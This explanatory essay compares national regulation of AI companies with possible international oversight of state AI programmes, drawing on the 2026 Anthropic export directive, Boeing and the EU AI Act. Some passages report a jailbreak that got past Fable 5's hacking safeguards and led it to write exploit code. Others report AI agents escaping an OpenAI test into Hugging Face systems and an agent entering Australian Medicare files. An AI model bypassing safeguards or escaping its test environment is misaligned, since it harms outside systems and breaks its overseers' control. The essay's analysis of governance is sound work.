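# Can international bodies oversee states' AI programmes as firmly as regulators oversee companies?

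## What is being compared, and what counts as robust oversight?

Oversight means setting rules for an actor, checking whether the actor follows them, and acting when it does not. National governments oversee companies in this way, including those that develop artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and within hours Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Most users waited 18 days to get them back. No international body, meaning an organisation that states set up by agreement, could have given the US government a comparable order about the AI it builds, buys or directs.

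### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying system and count as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting (a "jailbreak"). The model pointed out flaws in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of Amazon's report.

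The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

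Lutnick turned to export control law for legal authority. This law normally governs which sensitive goods and designs may leave the country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, identified two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security; an expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, is private and takes effect at once, without public rule-making. Just Security noted that Commerce had used such letters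 fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China.

The doubtful step was treating the use of a model as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question over the internet receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, called it "a considerable stretch" to regard that exchange as a release of technology. Mayer Brown cited three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that placed remote use of software outside export law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible. But he also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, presumably because its members thought the government lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued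 on 23 June.

The directive formally covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the quickest way to comply was to block all users.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model found were minor and that older models, including competitors', could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, later told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk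 itself. He also said that the decision had gone through no interagency review, since the law required none.

Negotiation ended the dispute before any final court ruling on the directive. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

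### Why international bodies need a state's consent

A regulator is a public authority that has powers over people and companies under national law, whether or not they agree. Anthropic said publicly that the directive was wrong but complied with it.

A state is in a different position because it is sovereign, which means that it has the highest authority inside its own territory and no other state ranks above it. The Charter of the United Nations makes the "sovereign equality" of its members the organisation's first principle. States can still bind themselves by treaty, a written agreement under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. A scholarly commentary on *Article 34* of the Convention traces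 that rule directly to sovereignty, while granting that it is not absolute.

International bodies have only the powers that states give them in their founding treaties. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that the inspected states have signed. So a government decides whether to join, how much power to hand over, and often whether to leave.

One large qualification is that the UN Security Council, when it finds a threat to international peace, can give binding orders to states that object and impose economic sanctions on them. This authority also rests on consent, since every member accepted it on joining the UN. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a substantive decision. Most developers of frontier models are in the United States and China, so the Council could in principle issue orders about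 AI to many other governments, but not to those two unless they chose not to use their vetoes.

### Three kinds of state AI programme

A state AI programme is advanced AI development or use that a government runs, funds or directs. The simplest case is a government laboratory, where a ministry's staff train a model on the ministry's own computers. Any rule for such a laboratory is a rule for the state. The leading publicly known models of 2026 come from companies, so this case is mostly a future possibility, but a government could build a laboratory or take over an existing one.

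Military use is already common. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the US Department of Defense and the national security agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 four American AI companies signed contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each. An earlier Congressional Research Service note (2026) mentions reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A state can use AI in these ways without building anything, and the model may be much the same as the one an accountant uses. An inspector who only counted laboratories or large computers would therefore learn little about how an army uses the model.

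A private laboratory under government direction is the hardest case to classify. The June episode began much like ordinary regulation, when an authority ordered a product off the market over a safety concern. Two weeks later the government was choosing who could have the product. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, said about a hundred institutions were approved, all of them American. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners. Anthropic then pledged to give officials early access to important models, to set up teams to work on "shared government priorities", and to supply the government with compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

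Much of this is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the framework. Anthropic also faces financial pressure, because open hostility with the administration could interfere with its planned stock market listing (Fortune, 2026).

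American AI companies retain some independence from the state. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it went to court when the government blacklisted it in response. But no one has settled how much government direction turns a private project into a public one, and that matters a good deal for the design of a treaty. If a treaty covers only companies and leaves each government to police its own, a government that steers a laboratory must also report and punish that laboratory's violations. If the treaty covers only state programmes, a government can avoid it by leaving the work in private hands and giving instructions informally.

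### Why other states have a stake

One reason for outsiders to care is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside the limits their developers set. This has happened across borders on a small scale. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Australia had no part in running the tests that led to the breach.

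Misuse crosses borders just as easily. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker in one country break into a hospital or bank in another, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they leak.

The remaining danger is a race. A government that fears a rival will get ahead has a reason to cut back on testing, even if all governments would prefer that everyone went slower. A government that slows down alone loses ground and may be no safer. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and named distrust between competing states as the main obstacle.

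Beyond these three dangers, Tony Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes less visible harms, such as cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in countries whose data its developers never used. The June directive also had effects abroad, because customers everywhere lost a service through the decision of a government they had not elected.

### The six powers

How firm oversight is depends on what the overseer can do when the other side doesn't want to cooperate. Six powers cover most of this, and a city health department's dealings with a restaurant illustrate all six.

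1. Binding without consent. The hygiene code applies to a restaurant whose owner thinks it absurd and never agreed to it.
2. Compelling information and entry. An inspector can turn up unannounced, open the refrigerators and demand the temperature records.
3. Stopping an activity. She can close the kitchen tonight, before anyone falls ill.
4. Imposing a penalty larger than the gain. If the owner saves $5,000 by leaving a refrigerator broken, a fine of $1,000 is just a running cost. The chance of getting caught matters too: if inspectors catch one such owner in five, the fine has to exceed $25,000 before the repair becomes the cheaper choice.
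5. Having disputes decided independently. An owner who considers the closure unjust can go to a judge who answers neither to her nor to the health department.
6. Preventing exit. She cannot resign from the hygiene code and go on serving dinner.

The US government showed some of these powers over Anthropic more clearly than others in 2026. It bound the company and stopped the activity in a single evening. It threatened penalties but did not have to impose any, so their size was never tested. Its power to compel information looks weaker, since the warning came from Amazon and the testing of models before release was voluntary. The separate dispute over the military blacklisting showed that the government at least faced courts it did not control. The government had based the blacklisting on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one, and in September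 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other.

Firm oversight can still be bad. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but objected to how officials used it in June, with little evidence and no set procedure. Of the six powers, only independent decision gives the overseen party much protection against this. A government deciding whether to submit to an international body would have the same worry.

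### Seeing, punishing and agreeing

Arguments about international oversight of AI often treat three questions as one: whether anyone can detect a violation, whether anyone can punish it, and whether states would agree to either. In June 2026 the US government barely had to separate them, because it already had a report of the problem, could threaten prosecution, and needed nobody's permission. Between states, the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to another is no. Satellites and informants might reveal a forbidden training project in a country so powerful that nobody dares to punish it. A weaker country might be easy to punish but able to hide its project in an ordinary-looking data centre. Governments might also decline to sign an agreement even if the inspection technology and sanctions were ready.

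Existing arrangements fall short in different ways. Accascina objects that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Oweke finds that current international frameworks have narrow scope, exclusive membership or no enforcement mechanism, and sometimes more than one of these problems. Better inspection tools would not fix a framework's failure to include the important states.

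The three questions also affect one another. A government is less likely to sign a treaty if it expects its rivals to cheat undetected, so better detection could make agreement easier. But it could also make agreement harder, because inspectors who can find a forbidden project might also see military secrets and commercially valuable designs. And if a penalty is heavy enough to deter a powerful state, that state has a strong reason to keep it out of the treaty during drafting.

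## How firmly do regulators hold companies?

National regulators have most of the six powers over the companies they oversee, but they can still fail badly. Although the US aviation regulator had enough authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, it failed because it knew too little about the aircraft. Most governments have not yet given any regulator comparable powers over AI.

### From licence to prosecution

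A regulator can act earliest through a licence. In the United States, no airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. According to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), the FAA did not certify the smallest version of the MAX until August 2026, largely because Congress had added requirements after two crashes. Similarly, a drug manufacturer must submit its trial results and cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. In both industries, the company bears the burden of proof and the cost of any delay.

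After approval, the regulator can demand documents and punish a company that withholds or falsifies them. Inspectors check whether the documents match what happens on the factory floor. If an employer turns away a US workplace inspector, the inspector can ask a judge for a warrant. When a product looks dangerous, the regulator can order the company to stop, which is often the fastest tool and the most expensive for the company. Fines and criminal charges usually come last. An agency can often propose a fine on its own, but a conviction needs a prosecutor and either a jury or a guilty plea.

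Regulators and companies can both turn to the courts at any of these steps. A judge can make a reluctant company hand over its records, and can overturn a fine that the regulator fails to justify.

### When breaking a rule pays

The restaurant owner's sum about her broken refrigerator can be written as a general condition. With G for the gain, p for the chance of being caught and punished, and F for the penalty, a company that cares only about money complies when

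p × F > G.

An AI company with an annual turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion under a law that caps fines at 3% of turnover. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the expected fine is at most $300 million, which deters only violations worth less than that to the company. Releasing a model a few months ahead of a competitor might well be worth more. The regulator would have to catch more than 83% of violations to deter a gain of $1 billion, and no detection rate would be high enough to deter a gain above $1.2 billion.

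The threat of a fine is only one reason companies obey the law. Some managers obey it because it is the law, and a scandal can drive away customers and staff. Regulators can also order a company to stop, which limits what it gains from breaking the law. A company that has to withdraw a model after a week keeps only a week's revenue. No fine can take more than a company is able to pay, so if a product could do more damage than its maker is worth, it makes sense to demand proof of safety before release, as regulators do for aircraft and medicines.

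### What inspections achieve

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, where injuries usually fall afterwards with or without a visit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency assigned at random in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. It compares 409 workplaces that had these inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

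Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. Both estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries runs from about 2% to about 16% (converted from the logarithms in the paper). The team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make it look as though an inspection caused injuries. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4% of them had closed, compared with 5.6% of the comparison group.

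A larger federal trial by the same three researchers found a weaker effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that they studied 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces entered in a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. An inspection led to about 4% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

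One visit seems to make a workplace somewhat safer, and it cost the federal agency only about $3,400. Neither trial measured how many other employers behave better because an inspector might come. But workplace inspectors mostly look for visible hazards, such as an unguarded saw. Software flaws are harder to spot, and the FAA went wrong in checking software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has limited engineering staff, so it delegates much of the checking. Federal law lets the agency hand certification work to private organisations, and since 2009 it has done so through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, according to Aviation & Airport Development Law's *DOT Inspector General Finds Challenges in Achievement of FAA's Safety Mission* (2019). Under this programme, Boeing employees approved parts of the company's designs on the government's behalf.

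The 737 MAX was the twelfth reworking of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and Boeing had not told pilots about it. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

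*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old design, and that the delegation programme did not ensure that the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work were independent enough of Boeing. The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company.

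After the second crash the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions even while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) still found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's production, and made 16 recommendations. The agency struggles to oversee other companies too. An audit of its oversight of United Airlines' maintenance found that a third of the inspection posts were vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*.

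The criminal case lasted more than five years and ended without a conviction. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with defrauding the government by misleading regulators about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken this agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026). The following year, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In exchange, Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor thought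 the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in March 2026.

The FAA's own penalties were far smaller. In September 2025 it proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations, some connected with a mid-air emergency in January 2024. At a 25% chance of detection, a fine of that size deters gains up to $775,000, which is very little for a maker of airliners. The prospect of another long grounding must be a much stronger deterrent.

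### The European Commission's powers over AI

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), acts as an ordinary regulator towards companies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

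The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security and independent testing. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models had attacked other companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

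This is a modest start, because a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the rules, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were headed "Simple request for information", though he thought them less simple than that. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can itself evaluate a model.

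The EU's dependence on AI developers resembles the FAA's dependence on Boeing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that even the EU's testing duty does not require an outside tester, so a developer can examine its own model and report the result. The Commission's right to do its own evaluation could be an important safeguard, but only if it has staff who know what to look for.

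The relative sizes of the fines are also a little odd. On 2 December an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For the company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $2.8 billion. The same company would be fined at most $1.2 billion for inadequate safeguards on a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

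### State laws and voluntary promises in the United States

Apart from the June directive to Anthropic, US federal oversight of new models remains largely voluntary. In a comparison cited by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, contrasts this with binding duties in California and the EU.

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding AI laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". A study that Schwab and colleagues cite found gaps in the reporting rules: developers don't have to report near misses, and nobody has to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. The law as signed caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.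 If a violation had a one-in-four chance of being detected, the maximum fine would deter only gains of up to $250,000, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fear of the fine.

The main federal addition since the summer is a White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but not a fine or a court order. An outside auditor could still find things that a government would otherwise miss, but whether that helps depends on who chooses the auditor and who can read the report.

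### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models that companies in other countries built. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, which they call AI middle powers, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They reviewed 101 laws, guidelines and strategies up to the end of July 2026 and recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

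The figures for testing are even lower. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six are binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea (the paper's abstract counts only the EU's). Ninety of the 136 allow some form of self-assessment. Incident reporting rules are similarly weak, as 19 of the 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report.

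Schwab and colleagues counted nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators and found that five of them, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian safety institutes, have no enforcement powers. Governments set up these institutes to test and study models, so they are regulators only in a loose sense. More importantly, the study found that eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it learns. Britain's AI Security Institute may be among the most capable testers of frontier models, but it tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make those companies change anything.

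A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an instruction to obey, so a rule with no legal force can still bind in practice. The study left out military and national-security rules, and the researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. Its framework draws partly on the EU's own law, which makes the EU look somewhat better than it should. These caveats do little to narrow the gap between testing a model and having the power to withdraw it.

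### How high the benchmark is

Aviation regulation sets a higher standard for stopping a company than for monitoring it. The FAA kept Boeing's best-selling aircraft out of service for 20 months, against the interests of one of the country's largest manufacturers, but it had earlier certified that aircraft without understanding the software that contributed to its crashes. An international body could therefore match a good domestic regulator without detecting every violation, but it would have to be able to halt a programme that a government badly wanted to continue, and keep it halted until independent experts were satisfied.

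Regulators oversee AI companies much less firmly than they oversee makers of aircraft or medicines, who have to persuade a regulator before they release a product. An AI developer in the EU or the United States does not normally need a safety licence to release a frontier model. The European Commission can legally stop a release and impose a large fine, but by the autumn of 2026 it had only asked questions. Powers elsewhere are mostly weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, cannot require companies to hand over test results. An international body that could require this of governments would, in that respect, have more power over states than the Institute has over companies.

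## How firmly do regulators hold their own government?

The FAA mostly deals with companies, while an international body deals with governments, which may be hard for anyone to oversee. A fairer benchmark for an international body may therefore be how well a country's regulators control its own public agencies. In the United States, public agencies break environmental rules somewhat more often than similar companies do, and regulators seem less likely to fine them for it. When a programme is secret, sometimes only a handful of legislators oversee it.

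### Public and private facilities under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do much the same work and have to follow the same US environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities (89% public) that each served at least 10,000 people. Their regressions adjust for factors including state, year, size, earlier violations and local poverty.

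| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| "High-priority" breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
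| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gap in violations is consistent but modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so a 9% increase adds roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to all types of facility in the EPA's main reporting system, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

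The evidence on punishment is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, since only the gap in air pollution fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their records cover almost every regulated facility, so even the smaller differences are some evidence of how regulators behaved. But the air data leave out cases that regulators referred to the Justice Department, which probably include some of the most serious.

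Konisky and Teodoro's theory suggests that a public agency would break the rules more often than a company because all three terms in the condition p × F > G are less favourable to compliance. The gain from ignoring a rule (G) is larger, because a manager who needs a new filter has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water bills. The penalty (F) hurts less, because an agency has no shareholders to lose money and the fine is paid by the same public the regulator is supposed to protect. The chance of punishment (p) is lower, because an agency often has political allies who can get a penalty overturned. The regulator also can't threaten closure, its strongest penalty, against a city's only waterworks, and Konisky and Teodoro remark that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

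The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, had allies of this kind. It wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act and another environmental law. It lost a series of administrative and court decisions, but Congress then exempted the dam.

Local governments own 87% of the public power plants in the study and about 95% of the public water utilities. The results therefore mostly describe regulators backed by a higher level of government than the owner. A national government's own programmes are a harder case, and the sample contains only 15 federal power plants. The nearest federal equivalent to a secret AI laboratory is probably the nuclear weapons complex, and its record is poor. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst called the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the nation.

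### Constitutions have no enforcer either

In *Law for States* (2009), the law professors Goldsmith and Levinson argue that no police force stands above a national government, just as none stands above states in international law. Sceptics often dismiss international law because it lacks such a force. A court that rules against a president controls neither the army nor the budget, so its ruling takes effect only if the officials who do control them go along with it.

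They therefore draw an unusual line between ordinary domestic law, which the state enforces against people and companies, and constitutional and international law, which apply to the state itself. Nobody can count on the state to enforce law against itself. Environmental law for public bodies falls in between. The federal government can force a city to obey the EPA, but when one federal agency regulates another, only other parts of the federal government can settle a dispute between them.

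Governments sometimes appear to obey a rule when they are only doing what they already wanted to do. A state that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them. Similarly, the US Supreme Court has seldom defied a united national majority, and when it opposed Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the backlash nearly destroyed it. But some constitutional rules do constrain powerful interests. Popular presidents leave office after two terms, and populous states accept having the same number of senators as small ones.

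Goldsmith and Levinson explain this much as other scholars explain why states keep treaties. A party in power may respect its opponents' rights because it expects to be in opposition one day, or because its members have come to believe in the rule. James Madison doubted that written limits alone would restrain anyone, and hoped that ambition would lead each branch of government to resist the others.

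Goldsmith and Levinson leave open whether the two kinds of law work equally well. They grant that international law may be harder to enforce, because states differ more in their interests and values than groups within one country do. Levinson later developed the comparison into a book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024).

### What courts, elections and budgets add

The best reply to Goldsmith and Levinson is that a government consists of many people and offices, some of which can act against others. A judge can order a named official to release a document. The legislature can refuse to pay for a programme. Newspapers can report that ministers broke the law, and voters can then remove them. Each can make a violation harder or riskier for the officials who would have to carry it out, even though none stands above the government. Anthropic, for instance, partly succeeded when it challenged its blacklisting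 in court.

An international inspector has much less help of this kind, and can't cut a ministry's budget or campaign against its minister. A state can give a treaty some of the strength of domestic law by writing the treaty's rules into its own statutes, which its judges can then apply, but this again depends on the state's consent.

The objection is partly right, because the FAA's power over Boeing is too high a standard for judging oversight of governments. But Konisky and Teodoro's results justify only a slightly lower standard. Most public waterworks obey the law most of the time, under a regulator that can demand their test results and take them to court. International bodies rarely have that much power over a state.

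### Secret programmes and states without independent courts

Konisky and Teodoro could count violations only because public facilities have to report to the same database as private ones. A secret weapons programme doesn't appear in any such database, and judges, voters and journalists can do little about a programme they don't know exists.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how few people may know about such a programme in the United States. The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technology in "special access programs", and weapons derived from advanced AI might well be placed there. The Secretary of Defense can waive some of the normal reporting to Congress for a programme. The department can then share information about it with only four people on each defence and intelligence committee: the chair, the senior member from the other party and two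 staff members.

Covert action, in which the government hides its own role, has similar gaps. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and he can renew that restriction after 180 days. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", and presidents and Congress have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

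The reply also depends on judges being able to rule against the government and newspapers being able to criticise it. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese AI company that challenged an order from the leadership would have little hope of winning. A treaty that relied on lawsuits and leaks to expose violations would probably expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, and American negotiators would have reason to object.

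### Security exemptions in AI law

AI laws mostly don't cover these programmes. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Military use doesn't exempt a system that also has civilian users. But the Commission can't use its new powers to inspect and fine on a system built only for an army.

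In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI treaty with a similar gap. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets a government leave out activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law. The government itself initially judges which activities qualify.

### How a state could bind itself

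If nobody else can restrain a government, it might try to restrain itself. Patell and Guest examine a case in which rival states fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to let it destroy their independence without risk. Those states might attack first to prevent this, so the US government would want to convince them that it would never use its advantage in that way.

The promise is difficult because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows which promises could work. Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise, and let m be a loss it accepts to look trustworthy.

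- If the government pays m only when it breaks the promise, breaking it yields V − m and keeping it yields 0. The government keeps the promise if m is at least as large as V.
- If the government pays m in advance whatever it does later, breaking the promise yields V − m and keeping it yields −m. The cost is the same either way, so any gain at all is a reason to break the promise.

An expensive gesture therefore proves little about a government's intentions, since an aggressive government would also make one to avoid an attack. The first condition is the same as the one for deterring companies, except that punishment is certain. But the gain might be world dominance, so m would have to be enormous. Intentions can also change, because a new president may not share the last one's scruples.

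Patell and Guest suggest several measures, some of which need no new technology. The Department of Defense could stop waiving reports to Congress on weapons developed from AI, and Congress could insist on being consulted before any use of force. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The details of a consultation rule would matter, though. An earlier war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack using AI might not meet either condition.

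These measures work mainly by making a broken promise embarrassing at home, so, like other domestic checks, they protect foreigners less well than citizens. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it.

The more speculative proposals rely on material losses instead of embarrassment. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that can fire only after an attack. Patell and Guest warn that a dominant state might not miss the chips, or might take them back by force, and that someone might unlock the weapons by faking an attack.

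They conclude that no single measure would be enough, and that even a combination might not reassure a rival who was sure of American dominance and aggression. They are more hopeful about a rival who is unsure, who may need only a little reassurance to decide against war. That seems right, but the promise covers only part of what oversight would have to cover, since a government could keep it and still train a dangerous model without proper testing. Most of the institutional measures are also easy to undo. Thomas Hobbes, whom Goldsmith and Levinson quote, wrote that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself.

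### Moving frontier AI into a government project

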